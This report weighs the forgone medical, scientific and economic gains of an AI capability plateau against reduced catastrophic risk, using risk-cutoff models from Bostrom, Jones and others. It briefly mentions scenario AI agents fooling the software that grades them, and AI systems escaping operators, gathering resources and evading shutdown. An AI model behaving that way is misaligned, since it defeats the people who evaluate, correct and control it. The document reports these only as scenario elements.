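# Valuing plateau worlds: forgone AI benefits against reduced catastrophic risk

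## What a plateau world is and how to compare it with the alternatives

A plateau world is a future in which the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) levels off before AI transforms the economy, science or the balance of power, while existing systems continue to spread. Its opposite is a world with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would count as transformative. A plateau world misses the cures, discoveries and income that transformative AI might bring. While it lasts, it also avoids much of the danger that AI escapes human control by pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend (misalignment), or lets a small group seize power. Valuing a plateau world means weighing the lost benefits against the reduced risk.

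### Four published plateaus

The plainest description of a plateau world is "Progress Stalls", the lowest of four scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. In this scenario, the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble the best of 2025, apart from smoother products and wider use. They answer factual questions well and handle short, clearly scoped tasks, but they still make things up, barely learn new skills and lose track of long assignments. They succeed more than half the time at software tasks that take a human expert about four hours, a figure the OECD reached by doubling what benchmarks then showed and assuming no further gains. The OECD compares the stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then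 settled near 500 knots. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reproduce the scenario in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They treat a stall, a slowdown, steady progress and an acceleration as all plausible by 2030.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, describes a higher plateau. In two of its five scenarios, progress slows only after 2028. By 2030 AI systems write nearly all code, beat experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, and speed up AI research without fully automating it, but they remain weak at open-ended work and original insight. Both scenarios score 1 out of 5 for capability, but they differ in almost everything else. In "Slow Burn", firms give AI little autonomy, the economy barely gains, and defences mostly keep up with misuse. In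 "Open Frontier", open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, come close to the best proprietary ones. The economy gains more, but attackers get ahead of defenders, and operators occasionally lose control of AI systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown. The value of a plateau therefore depends on more than the level at which capability stops rising.

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents its "Plateau" scenario as a story. Developers run out of high-quality internet data, AI agents learn to fool the software that grades them, and investors withdraw. Attention shifts to small, cheap models that run on phones and laptops. The story has two endings. In "A bright winter", a last, enormous training run disappoints and the plateau holds. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds, a rival releases a comparable open-weight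 model, outsiders strip its safeguards, and a wave of attacks follows. Because a jump in capability sets off the attacks, this second ending is hardly a plateau, and it is weak evidence about the harms to expect if capability stopped advancing.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

A plateau is currently a possible future or a choice, not a description of today's AI. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The Government Office for Science cites METR figures of about 4 minutes for March 2024 and 12 hours for February 2026. The leading models had therefore already passed the four-hour plateau that the OECD published that same month. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements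 above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it reports no sign that the exponential growth is slowing. The tasks are tidy and self-contained, and METR warns that an eight-hour result does not mean a model can do a professional's day of work.

Progress has since sped up in at least one laboratory. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anyone who expects a plateau soon has to explain what would interrupt this trend.

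From here on, the reference case is a world in which AI capability stays near its late-2026 level while use continues to spread. Its systems are more capable than those in the OECD's stalled scenario and less capable than those in "Slow Burn". This case is useful because the systems already exist, so claims about their benefits and misuse can rest on evidence. A higher plateau would bring more benefits and more misuse.

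The spread of existing AI matters because it would keep changing society after capabilities stopped advancing. Bengio and colleagues note that medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. Firms can also find new uses for old models, and developers can shrink them until they run without a data centre. A plateau world in 2035 would therefore differ a good deal from the world of 2026, in both good and bad ways.

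### Why the cause and the length of a plateau matter

A plateau can come from a technical limit, a loss of investment or a deliberate halt. The OECD mentions all three, but it and the other scenario writers focus mostly on technical limits and investment. The Government Office for Science leaves out intervention by the UK government so that officials can test policies against its scenarios. As a result, the deliberate plateau, the only kind that anyone can choose, is described in the least detail.

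If a technical limit causes the plateau, nobody has turned down transformative AI, because no known method would have produced it. People can then use the comparison to judge how sorry or relieved they should be, but not to decide whether to build transformative AI. A technical limit also constrains every developer equally until someone finds a way around it, and the Government Office for Science warns that slow progress could leave institutions more exposed to surprise when a breakthrough comes.

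If a plateau comes from lost investment, the knowledge remains, and development can resume when the money returns. The shortage also cuts safety research, as it does in both British scenarios. Such a plateau may therefore allow less preparation than a deliberate one of the same length.

A deliberate plateau needs enforcement and can fail if one country or company defects, but its designers decide how to use the computing power freed from development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models several rules for slowing AI, including a pause that gives all computing power to paying customers and one that moves the freed share into safety research. In the model, only safety research builds protection against later, stronger systems, so two pauses of equal length can leave the world with quite different levels of protection.

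How long a plateau lasts matters at least as much. A temporary plateau delays both the benefits and the danger, and its value depends on who dies during the delay and whether the later attempt to build advanced AI is safer. A permanent plateau gives up the benefits for good. The OECD's scenario ends in 2030 and CFG's in 2029, so either could describe a temporary or a permanent plateau. The British outlooks to 2040 allow for new AI designs and later breakthroughs, so their plateaus look temporary. Even calls for a permanent ban can be unclear on this point. Bostrom (2026) observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration against advanced AI, seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

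### The risk cutoff

Let *p* be the probability that going ahead with transformative AI ends in catastrophe. Let *S* be the value of success, *C* the value of catastrophe and *V* the value of staying on the plateau, with everything good and bad that happens there. Going ahead has the expected value

(1 − *p*) × *S* + *p* × *C*

and it beats the plateau when this sum exceeds *V*. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the risk cutoff:

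*p*\* = (*S* − *V*) / (*S* − *C*)

The numerator is how much more valuable success is than the plateau, and the denominator is the difference in value between success and catastrophe. Going ahead is the better bet only when the probability of catastrophe is below the cutoff.

A simple way to compare the outcomes is by average remaining years of life. Bostrom starts from 40 years without superintelligence, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age, and from zero if a catastrophe kills everyone. If success adds only 20 years, the cutoff is (60 − 40) / (60 − 0), or one third. If the AI already in use on the plateau raises the 40 years to 45, and success still brings 60, the cutoff drops to a quarter because staying on the plateau is now a better option. If some catastrophes are worse than death, *C* becomes negative and the cutoff drops again.

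Bostrom's own main case is far more favourable to going ahead. It assumes that superintelligence would produce rejuvenation medicine and hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent. That implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years and a cutoff of 97 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on two assumptions. The first is the 1,400-year life expectancy, without which the cutoff falls towards the one third above. The second is that the only alternative to launching now is never launching. A temporary plateau preserves the chance of a later success, so it has a higher *V* and a lower cutoff. Bostrom goes on to treat the question as one of timing.

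Economists more often measure welfare from consumption, so the result depends on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how much existential risk (the risk of human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth. They find that a planner with realistic risk aversion may prefer to do without transformative AI whenever the extinction risk cannot reach zero. That result reverses only if welfare can rise without limit as people grow richer, which in the formula means that *S* has no ceiling.

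### Whose lives count, and how much later years count

The formula's result depends on whose interests are included in *S*, *V* and *C*. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist now matter, while on an impersonal view, effects on possible future people matter too. Bostrom's 97 percent figure applies to the person-affecting view. He leaves the impersonal view for later work.

The impersonal view does not always favour caution, even though it counts the loss of every later generation against extinction. If a permanent plateau forfeits most of what humanity could become, its value *V* is small compared with the value of success *S*, and the cutoff below which going ahead is better can be very high. If the plateau is temporary, *V* can be close to *S*, which makes the cutoff low. Suppose for illustration that success is worth 1 and catastrophe 0, and that waiting lowers the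 risk of the attempt to 5 percent but adds a 1 percent chance of some other existential catastrophe during the wait. The plateau is then worth 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94, so going ahead at once is better only if its risk is below about 6 percent. On the person-affecting view, waiting has a further disadvantage, because some of the people alive today die before it ends.

Discounting, the practice of giving later benefits less weight, also moves the cutoff. With a constant yearly death rate *m*, a person can expect 1/*m* more years. A yearly discount rate *d* works like an extra death rate and reduces the total to 1/(*m* + *d*). At 3 percent, the prize shrinks from 1,400 years to about 33, far more than the plateau, which shrinks from 40 years to about 18.

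| Years left on the plateau | Years left after success | Cutoff, no discounting | Cutoff at 3 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 33% | 15% |
| 40 | 1,400 | 97% | 44% |

A better quality of life after success has the opposite effect. If life after success were twice as good as life on the plateau, the 44 percent would rise to about 72. Bostrom adds that when the difference in quality is large enough, discounting can even favour an earlier launch, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the better life. At a 3 percent discount rate, a benefit a century away keeps only about a twentieth of its weight, so an impersonal view that uses this rate gives people in the distant future very little weight.

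### Transition risk and standing risk

The probability *p* describes a single gamble, but the dangers of a plateau accumulate over time. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery carries a high immediate risk of death, while refusing it means a small risk every day. Transition risk is the one-off danger of moving to transformative AI. Standing risk, which the literature calls state risk, is the danger that accumulates with each year spent in a given condition. The distinction comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and the name "transition risk" from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, as Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) notes.

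Gan measures standing risk per month at a given level of capability, and transition risk per unit of capability gained. Slower development therefore does not by itself make the transition safer. Unless people use the extra time for safety research, it only spreads the same steps over more months and adds standing risk. A pause stops transition risk while it lasts, but the standing risk from models already in use continues.

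Small yearly risks compound. If the hazard is *h* a year for *t* years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*ht*). At 0.1 percent a year, the chance is about 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. Binder concludes from this that if standing risk never falls below some fixed level, waiting eventually ends in human extinction, so even a very dangerous launch of superintelligence is better than waiting forever.

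The argument depends on that floor. If the same risk of a tenth of a percent halved every century, the total risk over all future time would be only about 13 percent, and a society could survive a very long plateau. The dispute over a permanent plateau is therefore partly about whether a society without transformative AI could keep reducing its other risks, including those from the AI it already has.

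## Medicine and science a plateau would forgo

A society on a plateau forgoes only the medicine and science that transformative AI would deliver beyond the results of plateau-level systems, the AI that stays in use after capability levels off. Suppose superintelligence would cure a disease in 2034, and researchers using the AI of 2026 would cure it in 2041. Patients on the plateau would then wait seven more years for the cure. If those researchers would never find it, the loss is the cure itself. Comparing the medicine of a superintelligent future with today's medicine leaves out progress on the plateau and overstates the loss.

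### How a treatment reaches patients

The history of the drug rentosertib suggests which steps of drug development AI speeds up. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used generative AI to design it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and mostly affects older people. In September 2026, Insilico announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase III trial, which the company described as the world's first for a drug designed with generative AI (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

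Drug developers usually look first for a target, often a protein whose activity drives the disease, and then for a molecule that acts on it. Insilico identified its target, a protein called TNIK, at the end of 2019 (Proffitt 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). The company's fastest projects have reached a candidate molecule 9 to 18 months after starting. Its researchers report an average of 13 months in *AI Meets IPF*, compared with two and a half to four years for the industry. By the company's own figures, AI therefore saves between one and a half and three years at this stage.

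Trials in people come next. Phase I mostly checks safety, Phase II looks for a suitable dose and early signs of benefit, and Phase III measures the benefit in a larger group. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that from here on a drug moves "with the speed of traffic". The Phase III trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients at about 50 sites and follow each patient for 52 weeks. According to Proffitt, the plan is to enroll the last patient in November 2028, have first results in December 2029, apply for approval in March 2030 and receive it in September 2030. Of the 48 months between first dose and approval, recruitment takes 26, the last patient's year of treatment takes 12, and analysis, paperwork and regulatory review take the other 10.

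Better AI could shorten some of this, for instance by finding eligible patients faster or drafting the application. It can do little about the 52 weeks, because a drug that slows a gradual disease needs time to show an effect. AI might help more by choosing better drug candidates, so that fewer trials fail, but there is still little evidence for this. When Insilico's researchers published rentosertib's Phase IIa results in 2025, no drug from AI-powered discovery had made it through clinical testing.

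Rentosertib will take almost eleven years to go from target to approval if everything goes well. If AI had produced the molecule overnight, the drug would reach patients perhaps a year or a year and a half sooner. Insilico Medicine puts median survival after diagnosis at two to four years, so at least half of the people diagnosed when the Phase III trial began will probably have died before the planned approval date.

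Bostrom notes that getting approved drugs to people worldwide takes further time. Some of the delay has little to do with AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the Phase III results came out, possibly because the agency must give 15 days' public notice. A plateau world could change such rules at any time, and a world with superintelligence would face the same delays if it kept them.

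A plateau at the late-2026 level therefore keeps the time AI already saves in early drug discovery. It forgoes what much stronger AI might add, especially many better drug candidates and simulations accurate enough to replace some trials.

### Where experiments set the pace

Mathematical results, unlike new treatments, do not need to be tested on patients. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October 2026, and that a computer-checkable version was ready the next day. Plateau-level systems can already do this kind of work and would keep doing it after capability stopped rising. In mathematics, a plateau would forgo only what is beyond the reach of these systems, which may be a great deal but is hard to specify in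 advance.

In most of science, somebody has to run an experiment to find out whether an idea is right. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, models the consequences. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, treats intelligence as skill in choosing which hypothesis to test next. Let *s* be the probability that a researcher picks the best hypothesis available rather than one at random, and *r* the share of hypotheses that would pay off. The chance that the next test succeeds is

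*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*

If one hypothesis in ten is good, a researcher with *s* = 0.1 succeeds in 19 percent of tests and one with *s* = 0.9 in 91 percent, so the better researcher is almost five times as fast. The advantage grows as good hypotheses become rarer, but it cannot exceed nine times (0.9 / 0.1).

Each test also takes the same time whoever chooses it. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect chooser needed 9.4 units of time to make every available discovery when a test took one unit, as in a digital field, and 902 units when a test took 100, as in a physical one. Most of that gap follows from the assumption that physical tests take a hundred times longer. The model fixes the length of a test in advance, so it can't show whether a superintelligence would invent shorter or more informative ones. But in the model, better guesses about what to test help only up to a limit, so anyone who expects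 very fast medical progress has to expect it to come from shorter or more informative tests.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce as much technological progress in less than ten years as the world made in the last hundred. They expect AI to match the collective research effort of humans within two decades, and quite possibly sooner.

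Their calculation uses a standard formula from the economics of growth. If *A* is the level of technology and *R* the amount of research effort, then

growth rate of *A* = constant × *R*^0.75 / *A*^2.4

The exponent 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles the progress. Dividing by *A*^2.4 accounts for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. To make progress ten times faster, research effort must immediately rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, it must then grow by 40 percent a year instead of the usual 4. After a decade, research effort would be 21.5 × 1.4^10, or roughly 600, times its original level. In the scenario that MacAskill and Moorhouse call conservative, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it catches up with human effort.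 That is enough, by the formula, for more than three centuries of progress.

The formula includes thinking but leaves out laboratories, machines and waiting. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version in which researchers run out of tasks they can do in parallel and have to wait for sequential experiments. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then only just reaches ten times the normal pace. They concede that the case is no longer clear once ideas also get harder to find. They are more confident in the main text, where they expect AI to get more out of old data, replace many experiments with simulations in fields such as biochemistry, and plan the rest so carefully that each one yields far more.

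The century of progress in a decade is an average over all fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that it could happen with no progress in medicine, provided that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough. They name drug development as an area where the speed-up would be smaller, so somebody could accept their argument and still expect cures to arrive at about today's pace. Mathematics is among the fields where they expect the greatest acceleration, and plateau-level systems are already strong there.

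Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He cites his earlier writing for this claim. He also has a personal reason to feel the urgency, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The claim looks difficult to meet on rentosertib's timetable, at least if "cure" means a treatment that patients can get. A drug on that schedule would have to enter Phase III by September 2027 to win approval within five years of Amodei's essay. To win approval within ten, its developers would have had to identify the target by the end of 2025. For the claim to hold, then, trials would have to become much shorter, most of the cures would have to come from targets that researchers already know, or "cure" would have to include treatments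 that AI finds in that time but patients get later. Probably the best reason to take the ten-year figure seriously is that very effective treatments could need shorter trials, because a large benefit shows up sooner and in fewer patients than a small one.

Amodei makes his claim in an essay that calls for slowing AI development, but not halting it. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers use the time for safety work. A person can therefore expect very large medical benefits from AI and still support some delay.

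### Bostrom's go/no-go model

Bostrom makes the strongest medical argument against a permanent plateau. He answers the warning that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by pointing out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, which is some 62 million a year.

The 97 percent cutoff comes from his simplest model, in which a launch either kills everyone at once, with probability *x*, or succeeds. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a success, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Without superintelligence people can expect *q*₀/*m*₀ quality-adjusted years, and a launch gives them (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. The launch is the better choice when

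*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

In Bostrom's main case, *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400, which gives the 97 percent if the quality of life stays the same. The table's rows for 40 years on the plateau are Bostrom's results, rounded. The rows for 50 years apply his formula to a plateau on which existing AI and ordinary research add ten years to the average life.

| Years left on the plateau | Years left after success | Cutoff, same quality of life | Cutoff, twice as good | Cutoff, ten times as good |
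|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 1,400 | 96% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 40 | 60 | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 50 | 60 | 17% | 58% | 92% |

If superintelligence would bring only 60 years of life at today's quality, ten more years of life on the plateau lower the acceptable risk from 33 to 17 percent, but they make almost no difference if it would bring 1,400. Adding ten years for everyone alive would be an enormous achievement for plateau medicine, and a drug for one lung disease barely changes average life expectancy worldwide. The acceptable risk therefore depends much less on how good medicine gets on the plateau than on whether superintelligence would end ageing.

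On LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, several readers objected that 1,400 years is an arbitrary number. It is, but the exact figure matters little once it is large: 400 years would still give a cutoff of 90 percent. (The economist Charles Jones finds a similar pull in a growth model, where a planner accepts much more risk once AI can also lower death rates.)

The expected loss from a day's delay equals the full 170,000 daily deaths only if superintelligence would prevent all of them and the launch is certain to succeed. If it would prevent two thirds of them and the launch has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, the expected loss is about 90,000 lives, before subtracting the lives that a safer launch would save. Progress during the plateau lowers the figure further. The loss is still terrible, and Bostrom's timing models weigh it against the safety that waiting might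 add.

### Would success end ageing, soon and for everyone?

Nobody has stopped human ageing, so the belief that an aligned superintelligence would do so rests on reasoning about what very great intelligence could achieve. Even some of Bostrom's fiercest critics share this belief. Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!*, an essay that otherwise attacks Bostrom's paper, that the prospects for radical life extension with such a system do look excellent. Bostrom's 60-year case is meant to cover the possibility that ageing stays unsolved.

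A reader who is unsure which of the two cases applies can weight them by probability. If a successful launch had only a one in ten chance of ending ageing, and otherwise raised life expectancy to 60 years, the average would be 194 years and the cutoff 79 percent. With a one in a hundred chance, the cutoff would still be about 45 percent. A small probability of an enormous benefit dominates the calculation, which should make us a little suspicious of it. As Bostrom says, few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, yet that bet exactly breaks even in the simple model. He later uses a figure from health economics to correct for the lower value of extra years in an already long life. Applied to the go/no-go model as a power function, that correction lowers the cutoff for doubling one's years from 50 percent to about 40, and the 97 percent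 cutoff to about 93. The correction is too small to satisfy anyone who finds the main result absurd.

The assumption of speed is harder to defend. In the go/no-go model, the death rate falls to that of a 20-year-old as soon as a launch succeeds. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then spread across the world. A superintelligence might be able to shorten the trials, but that claim needs separate support.

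Suppose people keep dying at the old rate after a successful launch until rejuvenation arrives. Without discounting, a 20-year wait lowers the cutoff only from 97 to 95 percent, because most people live to see the treatment and then gain centuries. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the cutoff is 44 percent with no wait, 31 percent with a ten-year wait and 21 percent with a 20-year wait. Anyone who discounts later years should therefore care a good deal about how quickly a superintelligent world's medicine would reach patients.

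The model's remaining assumption, which one LessWrong reader questioned, is that everybody gets the longer life. If a tenth of humanity got the treatment and the rest kept their 40 years, the average after success would be 176 years and the cutoff 77 percent. If one person in a hundred got it, the cutoff would be 25 percent. These cutoffs are based on averages, but for someone who will never get the treatment and gains nothing else from superintelligence, the cutoff is zero, because that person takes the whole risk for no benefit.

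Another reader of Bostrom's post took the same point to an extreme. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the remaining 3 percent 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years, two more than on the plateau, so the launch would pass the test, though most people would find it monstrous. This does not refute the use of life expectancy when everyone faces the same odds, but it does mean that the 97 percent figure depends on everyone having the same chance at the longer life.

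Häggström objects to the exercise more generally. He guesses that ordinary people would refuse even a one percent risk of being killed by AI in exchange for a life of a thousand years, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a gamble. His guess is not survey evidence, and people close to death might answer differently. Still, a calculation of life-years does not measure whether people would consent to the risk.

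### Whether ordinary research and narrow AI are enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, deny that launching it would leave patients better off. They would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, but they think that rushing would forfeit the benefits. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that a delay would cost lives if superintelligence were not going to kill the same people. They recommend three other routes: ordinary biomedical research such as gene therapy and cancer vaccines, narrow AI built for medical problems, and preserving the brains of people who die in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

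There is good evidence that narrow AI can do a lot. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods, at their current rate, would have needed about 80 years to match what AlphaFold produced in one year. Much of the work of developing drugs remains, since a predicted shape does not reveal everything that determines whether a drug will work, but a plateau would not take AlphaFold away. Insilico is already looking beyond lung disease. Zhavoronkov thinks that TNIK could play a part in more than 60 conditions and perhaps in ageing, though Proffitt quotes him as saying that it will take multiple experiments to prove this.

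None of this comes close to 1,400 years, but it doesn't have to if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the risk. If a launch has a 99 percent chance of killing everyone, going ahead yields 14 years of life on average, less than the 40 years of an ordinary plateau. If the chance is 50 percent, going ahead yields 700 years, and gene therapy and narrow AI would have to add hundreds of years to compete. Their reply therefore depends mainly on their estimate of the danger. Someone who thinks the danger is moderate and expects superintelligence to end ageing can agree with everything they say about narrow AI and still prefer to launch.

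Brain preservation is different because it could in principle bring the same gain in lifespan. Suppose a person who dies on the plateau has a one in ten chance of being revived later, with 1,400 years ahead. Staying on the plateau then gives that person an expected 180 years of life, and the cutoff falls from 97 to 87 percent. At even odds of revival, it falls to 47 percent. Readers on LessWrong criticised Bostrom for leaving this option out. In a reply there, someone who appears to be Bostrom grants a decent chance that existing techniques preserve people well enough, but points out that hardly anyone uses them. The option therefore adds very little for the average person alive today until many more people sign up. It also relies on somebody eventually developing the means of revival. That is a reasonable hope for Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect humanity to build superintelligence after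 a long delay, but a much weaker one on a permanent plateau.

The same LessWrong reply agrees that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer for superintelligence. It adds that progress there has been slow so far, although AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Whether a halt would allow this depends on its terms. Bostrom describes the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose as covering advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better AI algorithms. Medical AI also needs computing power and better algorithms. A deliberate plateau that allowed these for medical use would forgo less medicine, but it would have to prevent anyone from using the exemption to build something more general.

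## Income a plateau would forgo

People on a plateau would still get richer from existing AI and ordinary innovation, so the forgone income is the extra that transformative AI would bring. That extra income could be enormous, but under the assumptions economists use most often, it does not justify much catastrophic risk.

### What existing AI adds to growth

Generative AI has so far had little visible effect on national statistics. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find only small effects on productivity and think the recent US pickup probably has older causes. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity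 over the past three years. The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. They attribute half of US labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2024 to software products and software research, and believe AI is already affecting the official figures. But most of that period came before generative AI was widely used, so their result is weak evidence about how much today's systems add to productivity growth.

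Forecasts for the next decade vary more. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu put the total gain over ten years at 0.53 or 0.66 percent, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expected 0.68 to 1.3 percentage points a year, according to a survey of estimates in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026). Both forecasts used the same formula with different assumptions, as the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains. In its simplest form, the formula multiplies the share of tasks that AI can help with by the cost it saves on each task and by labour's share of costs.

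Newer forecasts mostly fall between those two. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI to add up to 0.9 points a year to US total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. An earlier study by the same group and a co-author, quoted in the Conversable Economist blog post *AI and future growth* (2026), forecasts an extra 0.2 to 0.4 points a year of labour productivity growth if firms adopt AI slowly, and up to 1.3 if they adopt it fast and its abilities expand. BMO Economics, the research arm of a Canadian bank, cites estimates from the Congressional Budget Office and Anthropic. The Congressional Budget Office's is much lower, at 0.1 points a year. Anthropic's researchers first estimated that current models could add 1.8 points to labour productivity growth, then lowered this to between 1.0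 and 1.2 in early 2026. Anthropic sells these models, as BMO Economics points out, but its estimate is useful here because it describes existing systems, which are what a plateau would have.

Some high forecasts depend on AI continuing to improve. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) projects a gain of 20 percent over a decade by multiplying 19.9 percent of tasks by a 175 percent boost on each and by a labour share of 57 percent. The 175 percent boost depends on years of further progress, so workers would not reach it under a plateau. Even with that progress, the 20 percent projection looks too high. A worker who becomes 175 percent more productive needs 64 percent less time per task, and using 64 percent instead of 175 percent in the formula gives a gain of about 7 percent.

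If ordinary growth is 2 percent a year, these forecasts imply growth of 2.1 to 3.3 percent during a plateau. Three percent is therefore optimistic, and it would probably not last. Once every firm has adopted AI that no longer improves, growth should fall back towards its old rate, unless that AI makes research permanently faster.

### How fast transformative AI might make the economy grow

Economists who model transformative AI often assume growth of 10 percent a year or more. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15 percent a year. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. Growiec and Prettner consider growth rates from 5 to 40 percent. They reason that once machines can replace people in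 every task, output can grow as fast as the stock of computers and robots. Computing power has historically grown by 20 to 30 percent a year.

Ten percent may still be too high. If tasks cannot easily substitute for one another, the slowest-improving ones hold back the whole economy, however cheap the rest become. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises recent work on such "weak links" by Charles Jones, a co-author of the scenarios above. It also describes a model in which explosive growth remains possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones chose 10 percent for his own model of AI risk as a deliberately generous assumption about AI's benefits.

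US output is about $32 trillion a year. After ten years it would be $43 trillion at 3 percent growth and $83 trillion at 10 percent, so by then an optimistic plateau would forgo $40 trillion a year in the United States alone.

### Why extra income loses value

An extra thousand dollars matters a great deal to a poor person and little to a rich one, as Jones says in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, builds this into a standard formula for the welfare a person gets from a year of consumption *c*:

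*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*)

Here *c* is consumption, with today's American average set to 1, and being dead counts as zero welfare. The curvature *γ* sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. When *γ* is 1, the formula becomes *ū* + log *c*, and welfare can rise without limit. When *γ* is above 1, welfare can never exceed *ū*.

To find *ū*, Jones uses what Americans implicitly pay to avoid death. US estimates value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. In the model, this ratio is

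*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*)

where *u*′(*c*) is the welfare from one more unit of consumption. At curvature 2 the welfare formula is *ū* − 1/*c*, and *u*′(1) is 1. For the ratio to equal six today, *ū* − 1 must be 6, so *ū* is 7.

The table applies the formula to consumption after 40 years of growth, which multiplies consumption by 3.3 at 3 percent a year and by 55 at 10 percent.

| Consumption | Welfare, logarithmic | Welfare, curvature 2 | Welfare, curvature 3 |
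|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6.0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.3 times as high | 7.2 | 6.70 | 6.45 |
| 55 times as high | 10.0 | 6.98 | 6.50 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7.00 | 6.50 |

At curvature 2, people 55 times richer than people today are only 4 percent better off than people on the plateau. Even infinite wealth would improve a year of present-day American life by only a sixth.

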